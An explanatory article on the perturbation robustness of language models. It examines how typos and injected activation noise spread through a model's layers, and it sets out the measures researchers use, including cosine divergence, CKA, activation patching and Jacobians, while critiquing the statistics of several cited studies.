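# Perturbation Robustness of Language Models by Layer: Sensitivity, Causal Influence and Repair

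## What a small change does inside a language model

Perturbation robustness is the degree to which a language model keeps its answer after a small change to the text it receives or to the numbers it computes along the way. Most tests only count how many answers change. Newer research examines the model's layers, the few dozen processing steps between input and output, to find where the damage happens.

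Suppose a model is given this word problem: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. Each loaf costs 3 dollars. How much money does the baker take in?" The model adds 12 and 24 to get 36 loaves and answers 108 dollars. Then someone types "twcie" for "twice", and the same model adds 12 and 12 and answers 72. The typo swaps two letters in a problem of 140 characters, and a human reader would barely notice it. The example is invented, but it resembles the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems that researchers in this area use more than any other test.

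In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) point out that asking which layer is responsible for the changed answer can mean three different things. The first is sensitivity, meaning at which layer the model's internal representation of the misspelled problem differs most from that of the correct one. The second is causal influence, and the test is to put the correct representation back at one layer and see whether the answer returns to 108. The third is repair, and the test is to train a small corrective add-on, called an adapter, at a chosen layer and check whether the model now copes with typos.

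Labiosa and colleagues argue that these do not all pick out the same layer, and that in some models the layers that move most tend to matter least. Their evidence comes mainly from GSM8K, with some checks on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, where a model can answer with a single letter instead of a worked solution.

Strong models still have this problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every variant and every repeated run. The lower score does not measure robustness to typos, because it combines the effect of changing the question with randomness between runs. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception,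 and the team kept only starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

The closest figures for typos alone come from *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). As the typos got denser, the GSM8K score of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, fell from 96.8% to 95.5%, 94.3% and then 91.0%. Llama-3-8B, a much smaller open model, fell from 76.9% to 58.1%. Some of this decline comes from information lost from the prompts rather than from fragility in the models. Human raters who checked a sample of prompts across six benchmarks found the meaning and key information intact in only 63.3% of those with the heaviest typos.

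Small models also fail after much gentler edits. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) swapped the names in GSM8K problems or rewrote "60%" as "60 percent". Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, correct answers became wrong on 28.8 to 45.1% of problems. The top of that range looks high. Mistral-7B reportedly went from right to wrong on 63.1% of the problems with rewritten numbers, so it must have solved at least that share of the originals, but Labiosa and colleagues measured 59.6% accuracy on clean GSM8K for a later version of the same model. The two teams used different prompts and problem subsets, so the results don't contradict each other, but the exact rates deserve some caution.

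### From letters to tokens

A language model does not take in letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments. Because the tokenizer works from the exact string of characters, one wrong letter can change where it cuts. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "a young swan", where a stray "e" turns "young" into "youneg":

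| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | a | young | swan | |
| With the typo | a | you | neg | swan |
| Clean text, cut differently | a | y | oung | swan |

The typo forces the model to derive the idea of youth from "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to it. It also moves "swan" from position 3 to position 4 and shifts every later word by one, so a position-by-position comparison of the two runs matches "swan" with "neg" at position 3.

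Researchers handle the shift in different ways. Labiosa and colleagues average over all the tokens before making comparisons. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) overwrite activations only for edits that keep the token count fixed, such as swapping one token for another. Tsuji and colleagues use a control, shown in the last row of the table, that is spelled correctly but has as many tokens as the misspelled version. Any effect of the typo beyond the control's effect comes from the misspelling and not from the extra token.

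The control is needed because changing how text is split into tokens can hurt performance even when the text stays the same. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) forced the tokenizer to split unchanged text into smaller pieces, and models generally did worse as the pieces got smaller. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports the same trend across languages, steepest for Llama-3.1-8B and mildest for Qwen3-8B. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos, because a typo like "doctro" breaks a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces, while a tokenizer that already uses small pieces splits the misspelled word more like the original.

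### Through the layers

The model looks up a vector for each token in an embedding table. This vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, is the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the current sum and adds it to the sum. A token's hidden state, $h^{(l)}$, is the value of its sum after layer $l$.

Each layer makes two additions. Attention carries information between positions: for each token it forms a weighted average of vectors computed from that token and the ones before it, with larger weights for better matches. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of its own, then transforms each position separately. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models the update is

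$$u^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l-1)})\big), \qquad h^{(l)} = u^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(u^{(l)})\big).$$

Han and colleagues write a simplified version without the normalization, $h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(h^{(l-1)}) + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(h^{(l-1)})$. The normalization divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. It matters here because attention and the MLP receive the same input when a hidden state doubles in length but keeps its direction.

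Attention in these models never uses later tokens, so in the baker problem the hidden states for "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and" are identical in the clean and perturbed runs at every layer. The difference starts at "twcie" and can spread only to later tokens, and only through attention, because the MLP processes each position separately.

After the last layer, the model normalizes the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Whether the model answers correctly depends on the margin, which is the correct token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.

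Suppose the model is about to write the number of loaves for the afternoon, and each number is one token. In the clean run, "24" has a logit of 15.0 and "12" has 13.5. The margin of 1.5 makes "24" about $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ times as probable as "12". The typo shifts the logits to 14.2 and 14.5, so the margin drops to −0.3 and a model that always picks the top token writes "12". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the rest of the solution builds on the wrong number. If the typo had only cut the margin to 0.1, the model would still have written "24", and a test that counts right answers would not have detected the change.

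### Kinds of perturbation

A typo is an input perturbation. It changes the text, which in turn changes the model's hidden states. An activation perturbation changes the hidden states directly. The experimenter runs the model on the original input, pauses after a chosen layer, adds a vector to one or more hidden states, and resumes the run. This gives exact control over the size and starting layer of the disturbance, and it leaves the tokens and their positions unchanged. However, the added vector may produce a hidden state that no actual sentence would.

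Input perturbations differ in severity. Labiosa and colleagues imitate everyday noise with typos, optical character recognition (OCR) errors, stray spaces, wrong capitals, speech-like spellings and homophones. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tests a wider range on 100 maths problems, including rewording, noise, padding and contradictory instructions. Of the four models tested, all now old, the stronger ones handled rewording, noise and odd formatting well. All four failed badly when given contradictory instructions, though this is arguably a different problem from noise.

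Robustness to random noise does not guarantee robustness to edits chosen to do damage. Chan and colleagues tested this with a version of HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients, which show the direction in which its error rises fastest. At each of a set of randomly chosen positions, the attack lists the 50 tokens that should raise the error most, tries them, and keeps the most damaging one. As a control, the team put random tokens in the same positions. When the attack targeted 30% of the tokens, GPT-2's average error in predicting the next token (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) rose from 3.9 on clean text to about 8.5 with random replacements and 11.0 with HotFlip. HotFlip did more damage than the random control in all six models they tested.

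Percentages do not compare well between kinds of noise either. In the same experiments, corrupting 5% of characters raised GPT-2's error to 6.1, while replacing 5% of tokens raised it only to 4.8. This is less surprising given that if each letter has a 5% chance of corruption, more than a fifth of five-letter words will contain at least one error.

### Overwriting a hidden state

The reverse of adding a disturbance is to take one away. The experimenter first runs the model on the clean text and saves the hidden states. During a second run, on the perturbed text, a few lines of code interrupt the computation after layer $l$ and replace the hidden state at position $t$ with the saved one. Layers $l+1$ onwards then carry on from the altered stream as if nothing had happened:

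$$\tilde h^{(l)}_t = \begin{cases} h^{(l)}_{\text{clean},\,t} & \text{at the chosen positions} \\ h^{(l)}_{\text{perturbed},\,t} & \text{everywhere else.} \end{cases}$$

Activation patching, the usual test of causal influence, overwrites a perturbed state with the clean one. Shifted positions complicate this too. With the typo "youneg", the clean state at position 3 belongs to "swan" and the perturbed state to "neg". If both texts had the same number of tokens, overwriting every position after one layer would make the rest of the pass identical to the clean run. Overwriting a single position leaves the typo's effects at other positions.

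### How far is far?

To say that one layer moved more than another, one needs a measure of distance, and the choice is not innocent. Cosine divergence, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, registers only a change of direction. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, and dividing it by the length of the clean vector gives the relative change. Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands:

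| | Clean | Perturbed | Cosine divergence | Euclidean distance | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.04 | 1.4 | 28% |
| Layer B | (30, 40) | (33, 44) | 0 | 5 | 10% |

For layer A the cosine is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96, so the cosine divergence is 0.04. At layer B the perturbed vector is the clean one lengthened by a tenth, so the angle between them is zero and so is the cosine divergence. Euclidean distance is more than three times as large at layer B as at layer A. Relative change is larger at layer A, but it is not zero at layer B. Hidden states often grow longer with depth, so Euclidean distance can make late layers look sensitive only because their vectors are longer.

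Normalization is a decent reason to use cosine, the measure that Labiosa and colleagues build on in their layer-wise representation divergence (LRD). If the next attention or MLP step divides out the length, a change in length alone does not affect what that step computes. But the residual stream keeps the length, so a change in length can become a change in direction later. If the next step adds (−10, 10) to both vectors at layer B, the sums are (20, 50) and (23, 54), which point in slightly different directions. Their cosine divergence is about 0.0002, which is tiny, but the divergence measured at layer B would have been exactly zero.

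Once each layer has a score for sensitivity and another for causal influence, researchers compare the two lists with Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, which replaces each score with its rank and runs from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. For example, if four successive layers have cosine divergences of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, and restoring the clean state at each of them corrects 45, 60, 20 and 5% of the failed answers, then $\rho$ is −0.8. Because $\rho$ uses only ranks, one list can hold cosines and the other percentages, but a different distance measure can reorder the layers and change $\rho$.

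## Sensitivity: how far altered text moves each layer

To score a layer's sensitivity, Labiosa and colleagues average its hidden states over all $T$ tokens of a text, $\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t h^{(l)}_t$, and take the cosine divergence between the clean and the perturbed average:

$$\mathrm{LRD}(l) = 1 - \cos\!\big(\bar h^{(l)}_{\text{clean}},\ \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{perturbed}}\big).$$

Layer 0 is the embedding table's output, before any attention or MLP. Two statistics summarize the curve from there to the last layer, $L$. The slope is the linear trend of LRD across layers. The recovery rate is the share of the initial divergence that has gone by the end:

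$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LRD}(0) - \mathrm{LRD}(L)}{\mathrm{LRD}(0)}.$$

If LRD starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.02, the recovery rate is 60%.

### Two depth profiles

The team measured five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, using 500 problems per condition for most models and 200 for Llama-3 and Gemma. Typos and OCR errors affected 5% of characters. Stray spaces, wrong capitals and speech-like spellings affected 10%. Homophones, such as "there" for "their", replaced words at a rate of 20%.

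The curves fell into two groups. In spike-and-suppress models, divergence is large at the embeddings and in the early layers, and later layers remove part of it. In late-accumulation models, divergence starts small and grows towards the output.

| Model | Profile | Recovery, five other types | Recovery, homophones | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | Spike-and-suppress | 34.5–60.0% | 56.5% | Zero or negative |
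| Gemma-2-9B | Spike-and-suppress | 21.0–38.5% | 51.5% | Zero or negative |
| Llama-3-8B | Late accumulation | 0–3.5% | 34.5% | Positive |
| Mistral-7B | Late accumulation | 0–4.5% | 38.0% | Positive |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Late accumulation | 0–5.2% | 39.8% | Positive |

The labels simplify the individual curves. Gemma's divergence has a second, milder hump from layer 30 and jumps sharply at the last layer. Qwen2.5-7B also has an early spike, in layers 0 to 3, which fades before the main build-up in layers 20 to 28. That build-up is stronger in larger Qwen2.5 models. Only Mistral shows a simple gradual rise. Labiosa and colleagues do not explain why homophones are the exception. One guess is that a homophone is itself an ordinary word, so the model gets familiar tokens and can use the context to work out the intended word.

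The recovery formula should give a negative number where divergence grows (a rise from 0.02 to 0.10 is a recovery of −400%), but none of the 30 published values is below zero. For Llama-3 with typos, the average LRD in the deepest third of the layers is 5.9 times the average in the shallowest third, yet the stated recovery is +0.5%. Both figures can be correct only if layer 0 diverges about as much as the last layer while the layers just after it hardly diverge. That doesn't fit the description of a small early divergence that compounds.

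Setting negative values to zero would explain why none appear, though the paper does not mention doing this. But every value for four of the models is an exact multiple of 0.5%, and every value for Qwen is a multiple of 0.2%, which setting negatives to zero would not explain. Shares of 200 or 500 problems would produce these multiples, whereas averages of a continuous quantity would not. The published "recovery" may therefore be the share of problems that met some criterion for recovering, although for Phi-3.5 and Mistral this would imply 200 problems, where the paper reports 500. If so, these numbers do not support the claim that Phi-3.5 and Gemma remove 21 to 60% of the divergence. The division into two groups is better supported, because the slopes and the heatmaps of LRD by layer also show it.

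Tsuji and colleagues found a similar split with a different method. They searched for "typo neurons", MLP units that are more active on misspelled text than on either the clean text or the correctly spelled control with extra tokens, and kept the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference. Gemma 2 models had many of these in the first fifth of their layers and few in the last fifth, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models had many in the last fifth. All three families had many in the middle layers. The match with the LRD profiles covers only these three families, but the control makes it unlikely that changed token counts produced it. The split also varies with the number of typos, since more typo neurons appeared in Gemma's late layers when the text had 16 typos instead of one.

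Labiosa and colleagues also checked whether the profiles depend on the task. For Phi-3.5 and Mistral, they compared GSM8K with MMLU and with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The rank correlation between the layer profiles was above 0.95 for both models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that rise at every layer have a rank correlation of exactly 1, however different their shapes, but it rules out a profile that rises on maths and falls on multiple choice.

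A further check used three kinds of noise absent from the main analysis: inserted characters, swapped characters and hits on neighbouring keys. At the last layer, Phi-3.5 had LRDs of 0.016, 0.023 and 0.020, and Llama-3-8B had 0.066, 0.105 and 0.082. Llama-3-8B's values are 4.1 to 4.6 times as large, somewhat less than the gap of about five times that the paper reports. It is unsurprising that the gap persisted, because all three kinds of noise resemble ordinary typos.

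### Divergence and wrong answers

Llama-3's representations diverge more than Phi-3.5's, but it makes fewer new mistakes. On the same three kinds of noise, Llama-3 kept 87 to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi-3.5 kept 60 to 72%. Labiosa and colleagues scored each model on 200 problems that it had solved itself, and since Phi-3.5 solves more of the clean problems (85.4% against 78.4%), its 200 may include harder ones. Harder problems can't account for the whole difference, though. If the 200 are typical of what each model solves, Phi-3.5 gets about 51 to 61% of all problems right both with and without noise, and Llama-3 about 68 to 71%. This comparison covers only one pair of models.

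Within a single model, divergence does say something about failure, but only late. The team split the perturbed problems into those the model still solved and those it now failed, and computed Cohen's $d$ at each layer:

$$d(l) = \frac{\text{mean LRD}(l)\text{ of failures} - \text{mean LRD}(l)\text{ of successes}}{\text{standard deviation of LRD}(l)\text{ within the groups}}.$$

In Phi-3.5, $d$ is near zero up to layer 14 for most perturbation types. It rises in layers 20 to 27 and peaks in layers 28 to 32, at about 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.9 for homophones. In the other four models, $d$ is also largest in deep layers.

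These effects are modest, so divergence at the last layer is a weak predictor of failure on its own. If LRD follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a $d$ of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen failure has diverged more than a randomly chosen success 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for homophones is 74%. In Llama-3-8B, last-layer divergence differed significantly between right and wrong answers for only four of the six perturbation types.

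Labiosa and colleagues take the late rise in $d$ to mark the depth where failures "crystallize". A more cautious reading is that failures become visible there. Deep layers turn hidden states into predictions of the next token, so a run heading for a different answer will tend to differ in those layers, whichever layer caused the failure. In the early layers, LRD probably reflects how much of the text changed, which is similar for every problem at a fixed noise rate. Activation patching points to the early layers as the ones that matter.

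### What an average over tokens hides

Averaging solves the problem of unequal lengths, but it discards a lot of information. Shuffling the words of a problem without changing any tokens leaves the average embedding the same, so LRD at layer 0 is zero and computing the recovery rate would require dividing by zero. Changes in opposite directions at different tokens can also cancel in the average.

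Late accumulation is also ambiguous because LRD averages over tokens. The disturbance could be getting larger at each token, reaching more tokens, or both. If one token in a text of 100 is misspelled, only one of the 100 terms in the average changes at layer 0. More terms change as attention carries the disturbance to later tokens, so LRD can rise with depth even if the misspelled token's own representation is returning to normal.

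The first token can also distort similarity measurements. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, averaged activations over all tokens in small Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral models and found cosines of almost exactly 1 for any pair of words, even random pairs. One token near the start had such large activations that it dominated the average, and the comparison became usable only after the first position was excluded. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the effect to one early layer, after which the first token's hidden state points in almost the same direction for every input.

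Including the first token in the average can hide most of a typo's effect. For example, suppose a text has 101 tokens. The first has a hidden state of length 1,000, and the other 100 average to a vector of length 5 at right angles to it. A typo rotates that average, still at right angles to the first token's state, by enough to give a cosine divergence of 0.20. With the first token included, the cosine is (100 + 20) / (100 + 25) = 0.96, so LRD is 0.04. The measured divergence is four-fifths smaller, even though no layer has corrected anything.

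This could distort the depth profiles, because the huge values do not appear at every layer. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaMA2-7B they appear at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and shrink in the last few layers. If the other tokens diverged by the same amount throughout, LRD would still start high, drop after the first layers and rise again near the end. Gemma's suppressed middle and final jump look rather like this pattern, as do Qwen's early spike and late build-up. Labiosa and colleagues do not report leaving out the first token. The effect would not explain why Phi-3.5 and Llama-3 differ unless their first-token activations also differ in size, but it makes "suppression" an uncertain label until someone repeats the measurement without that token.

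Text length matters as well. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each hidden state as a vector $\mu$ shared by all tokens at that layer plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Averaging keeps $\mu$ and shrinks the noise, so the averages of two unrelated texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens have an expected cosine of roughly

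$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\kappa/m}\,\sqrt{1+\kappa/n}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

With the values from the test on random vectors, $\kappa$ is about 41. Two texts of 100 tokens with no content in common then have an expected cosine of 0.71, and two such texts of 200 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.83. In a real model, CodeLlama-7B, differences in token count explained 72% of the variation in how close Python code appeared to be to other programming languages.

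The few extra tokens that typos add probably matter little, because the clean and perturbed texts share most of their content, while the formula assumes they share none. The shared vector is a bigger concern. Its strength relative to the noise varies between layers and models, and where it is strong, all averages are similar and LRD is small. This may explain some of the fourfold gap between Llama-3 and Phi-3.5, which is another reason not to read LRD as an absolute scale of damage.

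### Comparing token by token

Another approach is to compare hidden states at each position and then average the similarities. emilyzfliu's *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* did this for the 12-layer GPT-2 small on passages of 128 tokens. When random tokens replaced a small share of the originals, the average cosine similarity was about 0.95 in the early layers and dropped most steeply around layers 6 and 7. Shuffling gave a similar but gentler curve. With half the tokens affected, similarity was 0.80 to 0.85 for shuffling and 0.60 to 0.70 for replacement. The disturbance grew with depth in both cases, so GPT-2 looks more like the late-accumulation models, although the different measures limit the comparison.

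Character noise gave a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 in the early layers, even at low rates. A misspelling such as "youneg" can add a token, which shifts every later position, so the cosine would be low even in a model that understood the misspelling perfectly. emilyzfliu acknowledges this and advises caution with the character results. The gap of about 0.3 below a perfect match is partly a real change and partly a mismatch of positions, and the measurement can't separate the two.

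Chan and colleagues moved from cosines to centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relations among tokens instead of the tokens' directions. Stack the clean hidden states at a layer into a matrix $A$ with one row per token, and the perturbed ones into $\tilde A$. Subtract each column's mean to get $A_c$ and $\tilde A_c$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert A_c^{\top}\tilde A_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_c^{\top}A_c\rVert_F\,\lVert \tilde A_c^{\top}\tilde A_c\rVert_F},$$

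where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tokens keep their arrangement relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has shifted, rotated or changed scale.

On a single text, LRD depends only on the average over tokens and CKA depends only on the deviations from that average, so a perturbation can score zero on one measure and high on the other. Suppose three tokens have the one-number hidden states 1, 2 and 3. If a perturbation changes them to 12, 14 and 16, CKA is still 1. If it changes them to 2, 1 and 3, CKA falls to 0.25, although the average is still 2. *Tracing Representation Progression* reports that a simple cosine per sample agrees with CKA, but it compares different layers on the same input, not one layer on two inputs.

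CKA has the other problems too. A few huge dimensions can dominate it. For example, Cárdenas Piepereit found far higher CKA between two untrained networks (0.81 to 0.82) than between the trained versions of the same networks (0.013 to 0.015). Chan and colleagues remove the five dimensions with the highest variance before computing it. CKA also needs the same number of rows in both matrices, so they cut every text to 128 tokens, which matches the shapes but does not align the words. In GPT-2, character noise and typos gave the lowest CKA and shuffling kept it comparatively high, but only shuffling and token replacement leave the token count unchanged. For the other perturbations, a low CKA may again partly reflect mismatched positions.

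Mitra and Kumar avoid this by computing CKA only on tokens that appear in both texts. The same approach would suit typos, which leave most words unchanged, but neither Labiosa and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues use it.

### Measures that rank perturbations differently

Chan and colleagues applied six perturbations to 300 Wikipedia passages: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffling within a window. Their models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. Besides CKA they measured the loss (negative log-likelihood) and the output divergence, which is the number of edits needed to turn the clean continuation into the perturbed one, divided by the length of the longer. For the smallest GPT-2, whose clean loss was 3.9, the results were:

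| Perturbation | Output divergence at 5% | Output divergence at 50% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.93 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.85 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.67 | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.66 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.54 | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| Shuffling | 0.11 | 0.51 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

At a perturbation rate of 5%, ranking the perturbations by change in output gives almost the same order as ranking them by loss ($\rho = 0.89$). The correlation falls to 0.49 at 30% and 0.14 at 50%. At 50%, random characters change the output most but rank fifth by loss.

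Much of this disagreement arises because the model has to predict the corrupted text itself. When half the tokens are drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, no model could get its average loss on those tokens below about $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$, so the overall loss is high however well the model handles the corruption. Character noise, by contrast, breaks words into short fragments, which may be easier to predict one at a time, and the loss falls from 7.2 to 6.7 as the noise rate rises from 30% to 50%.

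Intrinsic dimension gives yet another ordering. It estimates how many independent directions the hidden states occupy locally, using the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each token's hidden state to its two nearest neighbours:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln\!\big(r_2^{(i)}/r_1^{(i)}\big)}.$$

The more dimensions there are, the closer together the distances to a token's first and second nearest neighbours tend to be. If the second neighbour is always 10% further away than the first, the estimate is about 10 dimensions, and if it is 5% further, about 20. The estimate uses each run separately, so it doesn't require matching positions between runs. In GPT-2, heavy character noise and typos lowered the estimate in the early layers, while random tokens gave the largest increase. Intrinsic dimension therefore shows that the two kinds of noise disturb the arrangement of tokens in different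 ways, whereas CKA can show only that both disturb it.

The measures also disagree when comparing model families. With 30% random tokens, GPT-2 models showed a larger change in intrinsic dimension than Qwen2.5 models, but their loss rose by 0.86 less. The two families use different tokenizers, so loss per token is not strictly comparable. The measures do agree on HotFlip, which at 30% in GPT-2 produced higher loss, higher output divergence, lower CKA and a larger increase in intrinsic dimension than random replacements at the same positions.

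Chan and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small's attention heads, 12 per layer, each with its own attention weights. For each of the 144 heads, they measured how much more spread out its attention became under perturbation and how much of the lost performance came back when they restored the head's clean output. With random tokens, attention changed most in induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. A head's induction score had a correlation of 0.57 with the change in its attention, but −0.15 with recovered performance. For copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to, the corresponding correlations were 0.13 and 0.74.

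The heads that responded most to the noise were not the ones whose repair helped most. When the team compared heads within layers and controlled for the strength of each head's output, copying and recovery were still linked, at 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffling. The team still treats this as an association, because copying heads may have more influence on GPT-2's output in general.

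## Sensitivity to noise added inside the network

It is hard to tell from changed text what a particular layer does to an error. A typo always enters at the embeddings, so by layer 20 its effect has already passed through 20 layers, and the typo may also have changed the tokens. Adding noise after layer 20 while the model runs on clean text avoids both problems, because any later difference from a run without noise is due to the added noise.

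Much of this work comes from model compression. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Both leave the input text unchanged but introduce small errors into the hidden states, so engineers need to know which errors have little effect on the model's output.

### A product of Jacobians

For a small enough disturbance, each layer acts like a matrix. Let $\delta^{(l)}$ be the difference between the noisy and the clean hidden states after layer $l$. The layer's Jacobian, $J_l = \partial h^{(l)}/\partial h^{(l-1)}$, lists how much each output number changes per unit change in each input number. Noise injected after layer $l$ then reaches the last layer, $L$, as

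$$\delta^{(L)} \approx J_L\, J_{L-1} \cdots J_{l+1}\, \delta^{(l)}.$$

Whether a network amplifies noise can depend on the direction of the noise. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and each of the three remaining layers multiplies an error in the first number by 1.5 and an error in the second by 0.6. An error of 0.10 in the first number grows to 0.15, 0.225 and finally 0.34, while the same error in the second shrinks to 0.06, 0.036 and 0.02. An error of length 0.10 split equally between the two numbers ends with length 0.24, almost all of it in the first.

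Whether the error grows also depends on whether it is measured in absolute terms or relative to the hidden state. If the clean hidden state grows from length 10 to length 40 over the same three layers, the error in the first number more than triples in absolute terms but falls from 1% of the hidden state to 0.84%. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that hidden states grow by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B across the layers it covers.

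Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured the Jacobians of each part of a layer in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini. At every layer, both attention and the MLP could stretch a disturbance in at least one direction. Normalization worked against them. Without its learned constants, its Jacobian for a hidden state $x$ with $D$ entries is

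$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sqrt{D}}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{x x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right).$$

The bracket removes the part of the disturbance parallel to $x$, so that part remains only in the residual stream. The fraction in front shrinks the rest when $x$ has a large norm.

When the team disturbed a single token, the disturbance grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, its size was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so doubling the initial disturbance roughly doubled it, as the product of Jacobians predicts.

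Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for three larger models on 1,000 samples of Wikipedia text and multiplied them together. They summarized each product by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of its output:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2},$$

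where the $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the product stretches its main directions. In the two-number example these factors are 3.375 and 0.216, which gives an effective rank of 1.03 out of 2. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 directions and an effective rank of 6.7. Gemma 4 E4B has 5.9 and OLMo 3 7B about 42. An untrained copy of OLMo had about 326, so training produces much of the narrowing.

A random vector in 4,096 dimensions has only about 4% of its length in any given set of seven directions. Random noise can therefore seem fairly harmless in experiments, even if the network would respond strongly to a perturbation of the same size in a well-chosen direction.

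Compression research also uses a simpler, worst-case version of the Jacobian argument. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) bounds the growth of an error from layer $l$ by $\prod_{m>l}(1+K_m)$, where $K_m$ limits how strongly layer $m$'s update can respond to a change in its input. If $K_m = 0.1$ in every layer, the error can grow by at most a factor of 17 when 30 layers remain and 2.6 when 10 remain. This explains why engineers worry more about early errors. But every factor in the product is at least 1, so the bound cannot show whether later layers shrink an error. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) applies the same inequality to rounding errors.

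### Early noise grows, late noise fades

Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, measured what actually happens to noise. They took the clean hidden states of all the tokens after layer $l$, $h_l$, and added random Gaussian noise with a chosen relative size $\eta$:

$$\tilde h_l = h_l + \eta\,\lVert h_l\rVert_F\,\xi, \qquad \lVert\xi\rVert_F = 1.$$

They then let the model continue and recorded the relative error at each later layer $k$,

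$$\mathcal{R}_k = \frac{\lVert \tilde h_k - h_k\rVert_F}{\lVert h_k\rVert_F}.$$

The drift ratio, $r_l$, is the average of $\mathcal{R}_L/\mathcal{R}_l$ over a small set of texts. If noise starts at 1% and ends at 0.4%, the ratio is 0.4, so the later layers have absorbed part of the noise. If it ends at 3%, the ratio is 3, so they have amplified it.

The team chose $\eta = 1\%$ to match the errors that pruning causes. In LLaMA-2-7B, noise of this size grew when it entered at an early layer and mostly shrank from layer to layer when it entered at a middle or late one. Depth alone did not explain the difference, because middle layers only a few positions apart could have quite different drift ratios. At $\eta = 0.01\%$, however, noise grew from all three layers shown in the paper (1, 12 and 24).

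The growth of early noise fits Labiosa and colleagues' finding that the effect of typos accumulates in the late layers of Llama-3-8B, since a typo enters before the first layer. It fits less well with *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), which studied computation faults in three models on question-answering tests. Later processing partly corrected faults in the early and middle layers, while faults in the final layers reached the output uncorrected. This is unavoidable for the last layer, whose drift ratio is exactly 1 because no layer follows it.

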